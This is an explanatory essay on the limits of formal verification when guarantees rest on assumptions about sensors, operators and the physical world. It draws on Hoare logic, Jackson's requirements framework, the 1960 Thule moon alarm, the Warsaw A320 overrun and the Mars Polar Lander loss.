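# Whether human input and sensor data can be proved to meet the preconditions of formal safety guarantees

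## What a formal guarantee assumes about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, has a stated property. A proof covers every input of a given kind, whereas testing tries only a sample. Engineers have used formal verification on operating systems, satellite controllers and robots. It yields a guarantee, which is a proved statement that the system has the property whenever certain conditions on its inputs or surroundings hold. These conditions are called preconditions, or usually assumptions when people take them for granted.

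Many preconditions concern the physical world or the people in it, such as whether the road ahead is clear, the thermometer works, or the operator meant what she typed. Software receives only data about these things. A guarantee's value outside the computer therefore depends on whether anyone can establish, from that data or otherwise, that its preconditions hold.

### From precondition to result

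The standard form of a guarantee about a program comes from Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced the notation P {Q} R. It means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, then the result R is true when Q finishes.

Take a slow vehicle with a distance sensor at the front. The sensor supplies a number, `reading`, in metres. Three lines of program plan a move that uses up half of the room beyond a safety margin of five metres:

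```
room := reading - 5
step := room / 2
left := reading - step
```

The variable `left` holds the distance that should remain after the move, and the result to prove is that `left` is at least 5. Hoare's assignment rule lets us work backwards from this result, because whatever must be true of a variable after an assignment must be true of the assigned expression before it. So `reading - step` must be at least 5 before the last line, `reading - room/2` must be at least 5 before the middle line, and `reading - (reading - 5)/2` must be at least 5 before the first line. The last of these expressions simplifies to `(reading + 5)/2`, which is at least 5 exactly when `reading` is at least 5. This is the precondition, so the proof holds for every number from 5 upwards.

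Hoare cautioned that the notation gives no assurance that the program finishes. He also noted that computer arithmetic differs from textbook arithmetic. A sum that is too large may halt the program, give the largest number available or wrap round to zero, and a proof that relies on one of these behaviours holds only on a computer that has it. But once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, Hoare expected confidence in the results to be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

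That confidence extends only to what the program computes. Suppose a mud-covered sensor returns 40 when a wall is two metres ahead. The precondition holds, since 40 is more than 5. The program plans a move of 17.5 metres and computes that 22.5 will be left, so the result and the guarantee also hold, even though the vehicle hits the wall.

Proofs about real software also depend on assumptions, but on a much larger scale. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to the hardware. Its proof extends down to the source code and, on some processors, to the binary code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, which are that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one processor family and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices do not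 overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers consider this list an advantage because a few explicit assumptions are far easier to examine than thousands of lines of code. They also accept that "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world" will always remain, which people must validate by other means.

Proofs have meanwhile become much easier to produce. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude, its language model, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one processor design running Linux. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger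 share of the remaining doubt is about whether preconditions like these hold.

### The machine and its environment

The software engineer Michael Jackson supplied terms for separating what a proof covers from what it assumes. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) calls the programmed computer the "machine" and the part of the world where it will operate the "environment". For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. The two meet only in shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both, such as the motor being switched on or the state of a floor sensor wired to a bit in the computer's memory. Everything else in the environment is private to it, so nothing happens in the machine when, for example, a passenger tires of waiting and walks away.

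Jackson then distinguishes three statements. The requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true in the environment. The environment assertion, E, describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The specification, S, describes what the machine must do, in terms of shared phenomena only. They stand in the relation

E, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce R from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment.

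In Jackson's lift, R requires the car to rise to a requested floor and stop there. The machine cannot observe the car's position directly, so S requires it to set the motor's direction to upwards, switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at that floor to come on, and switch the motor off. E contains the facts about the lift that connect these steps to R. The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting, and it can only move vertically along the shaft. The floor sensor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. The motor therefore goes off when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car stops 0.25 inch below it. If the brake wears until the car travels 12 inches instead of 8, the program still follows S correctly, but the car stops almost four inches too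 high.

A proof about software shows that the program satisfies its specification, S. Jackson insists that programmers must be able to show that a specification is achievable using logic and the known properties of the computer, without appeal to the environment. A mathematician can also prove that S and the environment assumptions, E, together imply the requirement, R, but that proof assumes E and adds no support for it. Support for E has to come from studying the environment and from people who know it well. Even then, E may turn out false, because installing a machine changes its surroundings, and Jackson singles out traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict.

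There are also requirements that no program can meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a request cancelled if the passenger who made it leaves the lift early. Ordinary lift equipment does not identify who pressed a button, so no S would suffice, and someone would have to change the environment.

The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* applies the same analysis to machine learning, using the example of a smartwatch that should summon help when its wearer falls. Engineers can verify that the software sends a call command 30 seconds after a "fall detected" signal unless the wearer presses a button marked "I'm fine". But whether help arrives also depends on the motion sensor tracking the watch's movement, the wearer having entered the right contact, and someone answering the call. According to the chapter, engineers focus mostly on implementation mistakes, while wrong assumptions seem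 the more pressing problem in almost all discussions of safety and security. The chapter supports this judgement with cases but gives no counts.

### A robot that searches for a survivor

The verified search robot in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) shows where the proof stops. The simulated robot looks for a person buried in rubble, which is represented as a grid of nine squares. Its sensor registers the person only when both are in the same square. The robot picks an unchecked square, moves there and marks it empty if the sensor registers nobody. It stops when the sensor registers someone or when it has marked every square empty.

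The program belongs to a style in which programmers speak of a robot's beliefs. A belief here is an entry in the program's store of facts, and it can be wrong. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that works through all possible executions of a program, and had it feed the robot both answers, "human" and "no human", whenever the program asked its sensor for news. The check therefore needed no description of where the person was. Writing B for "the robot believes", □ for "at all future moments" and ◇ for "at some future moment", they proved these properties among others:

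- □(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)). Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
- □¬B human ⇒ ◇B at(x, y), for each of the nine squares. If the robot never believes it sees a person, it will at some time have believed itself to be in every square.

Neither property refers to a person. To prove that the robot really finds someone, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person if and only if it shares a square with one, it believes it is in a square if and only if it is there, and the person stays in one square throughout.

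Given these assumptions, the proved property implies that the robot finds the person. If the robot ever believes it sees the person, then by the sensor assumption the two are in the same square and the search has succeeded. If it never believes this, then by the proved property it still believes at some time that it is in the person's square. By the movement assumption that belief is true, and the person is still there, so by the sensor assumption the robot must believe it sees the person. This contradicts the supposition that it never does, so the second case cannot occur.

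All three assumptions are about the world, and the deduction fails if any one is dropped. For example, the robot can miss someone who crawls from an unchecked square into a checked one. It then marks nine squares empty and leaves, and both proved properties are still true.

Dennis and colleagues chose to verify the robot's beliefs because they hold that exhaustively verifying an autonomous system together with its environment is impossible. They also warn that when modellers build the world into an executable model, even they may lose track of the assumptions it contains. So instead of claiming that nothing bad ever happens, they claim that the robot never believes something bad is happening. This claim is much weaker, and a robot whose hazard sensor has failed silently could satisfy it. But it does answer the question they care most about, which is whether the software decides as a human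 operator would on the same information.

Sometimes even a claim about a robot's beliefs cannot be proved. A companion robot in the same scenario lifts rubble until its sensors indicate that the person is clear. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that the robot would ever believe the person was free, because the rubble might never clear. But they could prove that once the robot believes it knows where the person is, it will either form an intention to free them or believe they are already free.

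### From a model to a deployed system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the general point into one rule. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that sense and act on physical processes. They write w for the real system, e for the conditions in which it operates, m for the model that the engineers analysed, and x for material used during design, such as training data. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x. An operational guarantee G is a property of w and e. An assumption A is a statement about all four, and the rule is

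(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model has the property and the assumptions hold, the deployed system has the property as well. When A is false the rule yields nothing. The system may still behave safely, but the proof has stopped being a reason to expect it. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, likewise state that provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system, and they regard the fit between the formal model and the assumptions made earlier in the design as the greatest barrier to certification.

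The assumption that there is no distribution shift involves all four terms. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it runs. Some safety monitors come with a statistical guarantee computed from recorded data. If the running system receives a different kind of data, the stated confidence no longer holds, even though the mathematics is correct.

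Li and colleagues read 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and extracted 423 stated assumptions and 321 guarantees. They tagged each assumption with one or more subjects, for 637 tags in all. Modelling assumptions, such as how the model simplifies the system and where it is valid, made up 53.8% of the tags, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions had a smaller share in safety guarantees than in guarantees about performance or feasibility. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate. One exception they cite is a controller whose safety proof requires that at most k of any m successive measurements go missing.

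The survey supports only the claim that published proofs about systems that depend on sensors rarely state explicit conditions on those sensors. Its figures largely don't measure engineering practice. It excluded interaction with people, real-time scheduling and security, so it provides little evidence about how often guarantees assume that human input is honest or competent. Its search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification over studies of perception or deployment. Li and colleagues did the coding manually, and they concede that their broad tag for abstraction may have included assumptions about sensing. Page limits may also explain why some papers don't state conditions on sensors.

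### Conditions on the data and conditions on the world

The preconditions discussed so far fall into two groups that need different treatment. A condition on the data depends only on the received data. Examples are that `reading` is at least 5 and that missing measurements stay within the limit, which a program can check for any run of m once the run is over. A condition on the world concerns what the data represent. Examples are that the nearest obstacle really is as far away as `reading` indicates and that the person under the rubble is not moving.

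According to Jackson, people may disagree about whether one car hit another, but there is no such doubt about whether someone struck a particular key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the circuitry to detect key presses unambiguously. The key press is a shared phenomenon with an objective test, while who pressed the key and what they meant by it remain private to the environment.

In the three-line program, a programmer can remove the precondition on the input by adding a line at the top that stops the vehicle when `reading` is below 5. Whatever number arrives, the program then either stops or plans to leave at least five metres. No added line can remove the precondition about the obstacle, because the program would have to compare the reading with the true distance, and its only information about that distance is the reading.

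## Why a program cannot prove facts about the world from its data

On 5 October 1960, the moon rising over Greenland set off a missile alarm in Colorado. The radar station at Thule, Greenland, was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the United States was building to detect Soviet missiles in flight. The station had begun limited operation on 30 September, according to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that received its warnings. Echoes of its radar pulses from the moon raised the alarm to level five, then the highest. According to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official account by the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, the radar first reported something crossing its lower beam and, 20 minutes later, its upper one. The system was also supposed to calculate where missiles would land, but it produced no such predictions, so NORAD's staff treated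 the alarm as false.

Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the warning's stated certainty as 99.9 percent and notes that some sources describe the reaction as calm checking and others as near panic. Two accounts disagree on whether the data could have distinguished the moon from missiles, but in both, the designers had not allowed for the moon. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the echoes took 2.6 seconds to return but looked on the screens exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a technician's memoir of Thule, recalls that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts did not fit a real threat, but that the sheer volume of returns overloaded the computers. The memoir is not reliable in every detail, since it places the command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, whereas ADC's history puts it at Ent Air Force Base.

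Engineers soon modified the system to keep moon echoes out of the computer. Then vehicles near the radar reflectors, test equipment, and later satellites and their fragments caused false alarms, and each cause needed its own fix.

### Proofs, models and the world

In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that proving the warning software correct would not have prevented the alarm. Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the world, and write both the specification and the program in terms of it. Because a proof of correctness compares these two formal texts, Smith thought "relative consistency" was a more honest name for what it shows.

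A program and its specification can agree and both be wrong. Smith's example is a program that factors a number C and is specified to return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification, but its author wanted 2 and 7. If the author rules out 1 as an answer, the new version may return −1 and −14. A reader could at least find this fault in the specification. A moon missing from a radar model is harder to catch, because the program and the specification both leave it out, and the proof won't reveal the omission. Smith argued that simulations don't help either, because people build them from the same models. He also held that "we have no theory" of how a model relates to the world.

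In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aircraft accidents, argued that Smith's argument was much too sweeping. He pointed out that a description can leave something out and still be correct. "My jacket is red" is true even if the speaker doesn't mention the jacket's size. Some software also needs no simplified picture of the world. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers deals only with mathematics, and people can state exactly what it should do. Ladkin also used an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley against Smith. If designers had access only to their models, they could not tell whether a model resembled anything. They evidently can tell, so they have some direct access to the world, and in some cases they could put what they find directly into the specification.

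These objections refute the claim that every proof stops at a model, but they are much weaker when applied to the radar. Ladkin counts the missile warning system among the cases where it may be impossible to establish precisely that the system does what its users want. The argument from Berkeley is about designers, who can look at the sky, whereas the running program has only the radar returns. For systems with human operators, Ladkin recommends a conditional specification, under which the system behaves as specified if the operator does. He grants that ensuring the "if" may be "trickier", but says this has nothing to do with logical rigour. He is correct, but the precondition is still unproved.

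The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further than Smith. He held that people can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which have physical effects when a machine runs them. He called a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing a program's performance "not even a theoretical possibility". Ladkin replied, and repeated in Ladkin (2019), *Fetzer*, that if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and the proof needs one step. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that verification is impossible, but such a proof gives no reason to trust a real system such as a radar. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary.

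*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Jon Barwise (1989), contains the version of the argument that has held up best. Barwise treated verification as applied mathematics. People can learn something about the world from a theorem about a model if the model fits, but they usually cannot prove mathematically that it does. He called forgetting the difference between a model and the thing modelled the Fallacy of Identification. But he did not share Fetzer's pessimism, because people can have good evidence that a model fits. Models of computers are better than most, since people built the computers and understand them. Models of a computer's surroundings and users are far worse, and Barwise thought modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling these.

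John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, rejected Fetzer's conclusions but made much the same distinction as Barwise. In a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), McCarthy imagines a program that gives landing instructions to aircraft, and he considers two specifications for it. The first relates the program's outputs to its inputs, for example that it clears an aircraft to land only after receiving data that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second is that the aircraft land safely. Proving this requires assuming that the sensors locate the aircraft correctly, that the radio works, that pilots obey, that the aircraft function and that no others are using the airspace.

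All these writers focused mainly on what people can prove before a system runs. Once it is running, it receives data that its designers never had. Smith mentions an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel and uses cameras or force sensors to check how well its internal model matched reality. But a program cannot use such data to prove that its preconditions about the world hold.

### The argument from identical readings

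A short argument shows when a program can prove from its data that a precondition holds. Let W be the set of possible states of the world, where each state includes the sensor's condition. In state w, the program receives the reading s(w). Let P be the set of states in which the precondition holds. A check is any rule c that takes a reading and returns "accept" or "reject".

Suppose that W contains two states, w₁ in P and w₂ outside it, with the same reading:

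s(w₁) = s(w₂), and therefore c(s(w₁)) = c(s(w₂)).

The check gives the same answer in both states, so it either wrongly accepts in w₂ or wrongly rejects in w₁. The vehicle from the previous section has this problem when its sensor returns 40, which could mean a clean sensor with a wall 40 metres ahead or a mud-covered sensor with a wall two metres ahead.

The converse also holds. Call two states a mixed pair if they produce the same reading but only one of them meets the precondition. If W contains no mixed pair, the states that produce a given reading are either all in P or all outside it, so a program that accepts a reading whenever some state in P produces it is always right. A program can therefore decide a precondition from its readings exactly when W contains no mixed pair.

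The argument applies to any check, from a single comparison to the most capable AI system anyone ever builds, because c can be any rule. It also applies to checks that decide partly at random. If such a check accepts the shared reading with probability p, it errs with probability p in w₂ and 1 − p in w₁, and one of these is at least one half. The argument still holds if a "reading" contains a year of records from a hundred sensors, although more data will usually leave fewer mixed pairs.

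Engineers can change a sensor so that a particular pair of states no longer produces the same readings, as they did at Thule. McManus describes a device called the "Moon Gater", which shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half when moonrise was due. It presumably worked because an echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the receiver was on a different frequency. If Time is right about the screens, the engineers had separated two states that used to look alike. If McManus is right about the angles and speeds, the data already separated them and the software made poor use of the difference, so the alarm illustrates Smith's point about incomplete models better than it illustrates the argument from identical readings.

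A later false alarm, on 9 November 1979, is a clearer example. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that software simulating a Soviet attack fed into NORAD's regular warning display. Newspapers blamed an operator for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Such a simulation is meant to generate the same data as a real attack, so nobody could have relied on analysis of the display to reveal the error. The national security adviser was about to telephone the president when he learned that other warning systems, a separate source of data, had detected no launches.

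Whether mixed pairs exist depends on facts about the world, namely which states can occur and how the sensor responds in each. A programmer can write these facts into the program as a table, but the readings alone cannot confirm that the table is correct, because a sensor that does not match the table may produce the same readings in one state that a matching sensor would produce in another.

Data can still be evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after a reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the reading's probabilities under the two explanations. If the reading is equally likely under both, the odds do not change. Suppose the odds that the vehicle's sensor is muddy start at 1 to 1,000, and that a muddy sensor always returns 40 while a clean one returns 40 a tenth of the time. After a reading of 40, the odds of mud are 1 to 100. The calculation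 is sound, but its three starting numbers came from somebody's knowledge of sensors and mud.

### Exchanging one precondition for another

A check may reject some safe states as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. It must therefore accept a reading only if every state that could produce that reading meets the precondition.

Take a guarantee that holds when the gap to the vehicle in front is at least 10 metres. Write d for the true gap and r for the reading, and suppose the engineers assume that the sensor is accurate to half a metre:

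|r − d| ≤ 0.5, and therefore d ≥ r − 0.5.

If the program accepts only readings of 10.5 or more, d is at least 10 whenever it accepts. A lower threshold would not guarantee this, since a reading of 10.4 is compatible with a gap of 9.9. The program can also refuse safe journeys, because a true gap of 10.9 metres may produce a reading of 10.4. Only gaps of 11 metres or more are certain to be accepted.

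The proof now assumes that the sensor's error is at most half a metre, instead of assuming anything directly about the gap. The engineers have removed from W every state with a larger error, and none of the remaining unsafe states can produce an accepted reading. But removing states from the proof doesn't prevent them from occurring. If mud pushes the error to three metres, the program will accept a reading of 10.5 metres when the other vehicle is 7.5 metres away.

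This is still often a good exchange. The gap changes from second to second and nobody can measure it in advance, but technicians can test a sensor's error bound on a bench against known distances, and the same bound applies to every gap the vehicle meets. However, the bound is also a condition on the world, so the same question arises about it. The bench tests support the bound if the reference distances were right, if the sensor has not changed since, and if the road resembles the bench in whatever respects affect the error. A self-test inside the sensor could look for changes, but its result is another reading, which is reliable only if the self-test works. A second sensor could confirm the first, assuming the two don't fail together.

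Each step in this regress shows only that the precondition holds if some other condition holds, and the regress never ends in a condition on the data alone. A reading of r = 12 does not imply a distance of d ≥ 10, because r = 12 is logically consistent with d = 2. The proof therefore always needs a premise that connects readings with distances.

McCarthy discusses a similar regress in verification, where a program checks proofs and someone must then verify the checker. He gives two reasons for stopping there. Many people use the same proof checker, so it is worth having people examine it very closely. Its developers can also use it to check proofs about itself. McCarthy admits that this is not conclusive in principle, but he thinks a bug is unlikely to be of the one kind that would make the checker wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness.

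Engineers likewise stop the regress about sensors at a premise they can support by means other than proof. A good stopping point is a simple statement about something that changes slowly and that people have measured many times. Experience is an important source of support. Smith observed that people usually accept a program because it has worked well for a long time where it is meant to be used, and he considered a proof "at best added insurance". The amount of support a premise needs depends on what happens if it is false. A half-metre error bound tested well enough for a warehouse cart may need far more testing before anyone relies on it at motorway speed.

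### The qualification problem

The argument so far assumes that the precondition has been written down. Years before his reply to Fetzer, McCarthy pointed out that nobody can write down all the preconditions for an action in the real world, and he named this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat must not leak, and it must have unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However long the list becomes, anyone can think of another condition to add, so nobody could ever cross if someone had to confirm every condition first.

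Smith found the same difficulty in specifying a refrigerator. A buyer might specify an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power limit of 200 watts, a price and a volume, and still receive one that fires projectiles when the door opens. The temperature range also won't hold if the owner puts a running toaster inside, turns the refrigerator upside down or unplugs it. People handle such cases with common sense, which they have never managed to write out as a list. McCarthy's five assumptions for the landing program are also incomplete, since they include nothing about a fallen branch on the runway.

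McCarthy's remedy was a form of reasoning that treats an action as possible unless some known fact prevents it. This lets a planner act, but one new fact, such as a hole in the boat, can overturn a conclusion reached this way, whereas the conclusion of an ordinary proof still follows when premises are added.

The problem affects the proof less than one might expect, because engineers can state a precondition in terms of an effect, without listing the causes. The bound |r − d| ≤ 0.5 excludes any larger error, whether it comes from mud, fog, a loose bracket or something nobody has thought of. But anyone who has to justify the bound must ask what could cause a larger error, and that list has no end. The operators at Thule learned of such causes one by one, through false alarms.

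This problem is more serious in some settings than in others. Smith allows that some domains, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of arriving aircraft, have objects and relationships regular enough to define in advance. He contrasts them with conflict negotiations and with any situation that involves deliberate human action. Unlike the argument from identical readings, the claim that no list is ever complete is a generalisation from experience, not a theorem.

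### Where the argument does not apply

This limit does not apply to conditions on the data or to facts about the computation. Whether a number lies between 0 and 100 depends only on the number, so any two states of the world that produce the same reading must both meet that condition or both fail it. As Thomas noted in *Fetzer* (2019), people can also prove that a program will never overflow for any combination of inputs.

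A program may also be safe whatever input it receives. For example, a drug pump might adjust the dose according to readings from the patient, with a last line of code that limits the total to 20 milligrams a day. A proof can cover every possible sequence of readings, including false ones, and show that the program never commands more than that. The safety guarantee then has no precondition about the patient sensors, but it still requires that the drug has the strength on the label, that the pump delivers what the program commands, and that 20 milligrams a day is harmless to this patient.

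More generally, a program can act safely without determining which state it is in if, for each reading, it has an action that is safe in every state that could have produced that reading. If the slow vehicle stays where it is, it will not hit the wall, whether its sensor is clean or muddy. Such an action does not always exist. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop. Even when one exists, it may be of little use, as when a vehicle stays safe only by never moving.

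Finally, people can sometimes make a precondition true by physical construction. In some lifts, the gate closes an electrical contact in the motor's circuit. Opening the gate breaks the circuit and stops the motor, whatever the program commands, so the program does not have to infer from a reading that the gate is shut while the car is moving. This shrinks W as the error bound did, but through a physical mechanism instead of an assumption. The contact can still weld shut, or a mechanic can bridge it with wire, but the remaining doubt is about one small part that an inspector can examine.

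### A different limit from undecidability

Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. These results exclude a single method that works for all programs, but people have proved a great deal about particular ones, including seL4. Crocker, who works on software verification, reports in *Fetzer* (2019) hearing several times the mistaken claim that the halting problem proves that nobody can prove software correct.

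These results also have nothing to do with sensors. In Rice's theorem, the whole program text is available, but no procedure can extract the answer from it in every case. When a safe state and an unsafe state produce identical readings, the data doesn't contain the answer. In the smallest example, a sensor returns 0 or 1, and the world has one safe state and one unsafe state, both of which produce 0. There are four possible checks, since each reading can lead to "accept" or "reject". All four fail, because a check that accepts 0 accepts the unsafe state and a check that rejects 0 rejects the safe one. Programmers can often get round Rice's theorem by writing programs in a restricted style or by using a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", but removing a mixed pair like this one requires changing the sensor or the world.

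## How working sensors mislead: proxies, range and delay

A sensor can be clean, undamaged and within its specification and still mislead the program that reads it. A physical quantity passes through several steps before it becomes a number in memory, and each step preserves the relevant information only if some assumption holds.

### From a quantity to a number

Suppose the slow vehicle measures distance with ultrasound. A transmitter emits a click, a microphone converts the echo into an electrical signal (a step engineers call transduction), and a circuit times the interval between click and echo. The sensor measures time, which gives the correct distance only if the sound travelled at the expected speed and the echo came from the nearest obstacle. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second at 20 degrees Celsius but only about 331 at freezing point. A sensor calibrated for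 20 degrees therefore gives a reading of 10 metres at freezing point when the wall is about 9.65 metres away.

The computer then samples the signal, perhaps ten times a second, on the assumption that nothing important happens between samples. Next, a filter treats brief changes as noise and removes them. If it takes the median of the last five samples, one or two stray values have no effect, but neither does a real obstacle that appears in only two samples. Even an obstacle that stays changes the output only at the third sample.

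Conversion stores the result as a number of limited size in an agreed unit. A single byte that counts tenths of a metre goes no higher than 25.5 metres, so the designers must assume that larger distances don't matter. They must also assume that every program reading the byte uses the same unit. Finally, the number travels over a cable or network to the program that needs it, and the designers must assume that messages arrive intact, in order and promptly. If the link stalls, the last number stays in memory and looks like a new one.

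Even when all these assumptions hold, the sensor may measure the wrong thing. The echo's travel time is a proxy for distance, meaning a quantity engineers measure in place of the fact that matters. Software often has to rely on proxies alone, for instance to determine whether an aircraft has landed.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

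The A320 slows down on the ground using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' exhaust forwards. Opening either at the wrong moment in flight could cause a crash, so the software keeps both shut until its sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground.

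*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the official inquiry by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, sets out the conditions. The spoilers could open if the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears each carried at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both turned at more than 72 knots. The reversers needed that load on both struts. The wheel brakes depended on wheel speed, but the report gives their threshold as 72 knots in one place and as a fraction of a computed reference speed in another.

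The report's data yield this sequence, with times counted from the first contact and distances from the start of the runway:

| Time | Distance | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches down |
| 3 s | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches down |
| 4 s | 1,112 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 s | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers touchdown |
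| 11 s | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach full extension |
| about 13 s | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 s | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers reach full available power |
| 31 s | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 s | 2,890 m | 58 knots | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The crew had approached about 20 knots faster than normal and banked to the right against the crosswind. At that speed the wings still held up most of the aircraft's weight. Each of the two struts had to carry 6,300 kilograms, which together made a little over a fifth of the landing weight. The alternative condition failed because the wheels were turning too slowly. The Main Commission found that the tyres were aquaplaning, probably from the start. They rode on a film of water and had too little grip to spin up quickly.

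Even the left gear's recorded touchdown time comes from a switch in the strut. Six seconds before that time, the nose wheel was down and the aircraft was within a degree of level, so the left tyres may already have been touching the runway, but too lightly to close the switch.

In Jackson's terms, the requirement R concerns the aircraft and the runway, while the specification S can mention only signals that the software receives. Write "loaded" for the signal that both struts carry enough weight and "spinning" for the signal that both sets of wheels turn fast enough. For spoilers that the crew has armed, the three statements are:

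- R: the spoilers can open ⇔ the aircraft is on the runway
- S: the spoilers can open ⇔ (loaded ∨ spinning)
- E: the aircraft is on the runway ⇔ (loaded ∨ spinning)

R follows from E and S by substitution. The environment assertion, E, makes two claims. One is that neither signal appears in flight, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The other claim is

the aircraft is on the runway ⇒ (loaded ∨ spinning),

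and this was false for about nine seconds. The delay is no evidence that the software departed from S. A correct proof that it met S would not have made the spoilers open any sooner.

The pilots' operating manual blurred the difference between touchdown and the sensor signal for it by stating that the spoilers extend when the main landing gear touches down. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* recommends using two variables for each such condition, one for the fact and one for its sensed value.

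A better proxy was hard to find. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, recorded zero feet at the first contact and two feet five seconds later, so it could not reliably show whether a wheel was touching. A program that accepted one loaded strut might open the spoilers on an aircraft that was about to bounce. The pilots had no way to override the lock based on their own evidence, and the Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. But the pilots' evidence was imperfect too, since the first contact gave them the false impression that both main gears were down.

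The inquiry blamed the accident mainly on the crew's decisions, not the braking logic. It listed the aircraft's design and gaps in the operating manual as contributing factors. The crew landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, although the limit was 10 and the cockpit instruments displayed the wind. They could still have broken off the landing. But Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed when pilots expected sudden changes in wind, provided the runway was long enough, and it didn't explain how to calculate the extra distance. A storm front brought the rain and the tailwind, and three of the four main tyres had considerably worn treads.

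Between the left gear's recorded touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by an average of 1.9 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, nine seconds earlier, it would have stopped about 40 metres before the end. That margin is too small for such a rough estimate to show whether earlier braking would have kept the aircraft on the runway, but if it had still overrun, it would certainly have been moving much more slowly.

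### A jolt and a saturated gyroscope

The strut signal at Warsaw came too late, but a touchdown signal can also come too early. That is probably how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA, and its review board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses little doubt about this cause, though nobody can be certain because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent.

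Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the software was to shut down the descent engines. In tests, the jolt of the legs unfolding typically produced a false touchdown signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a signal only if it appeared in two consecutive samples. This filter removed every signal shorter than 10 milliseconds and passed every signal of 20 milliseconds or more. Whether a signal between those lengths passed depended on when it began. JPL describes two tests of a later lander at Martian temperatures, and in each at least one leg produced a signal that would have passed the filter.

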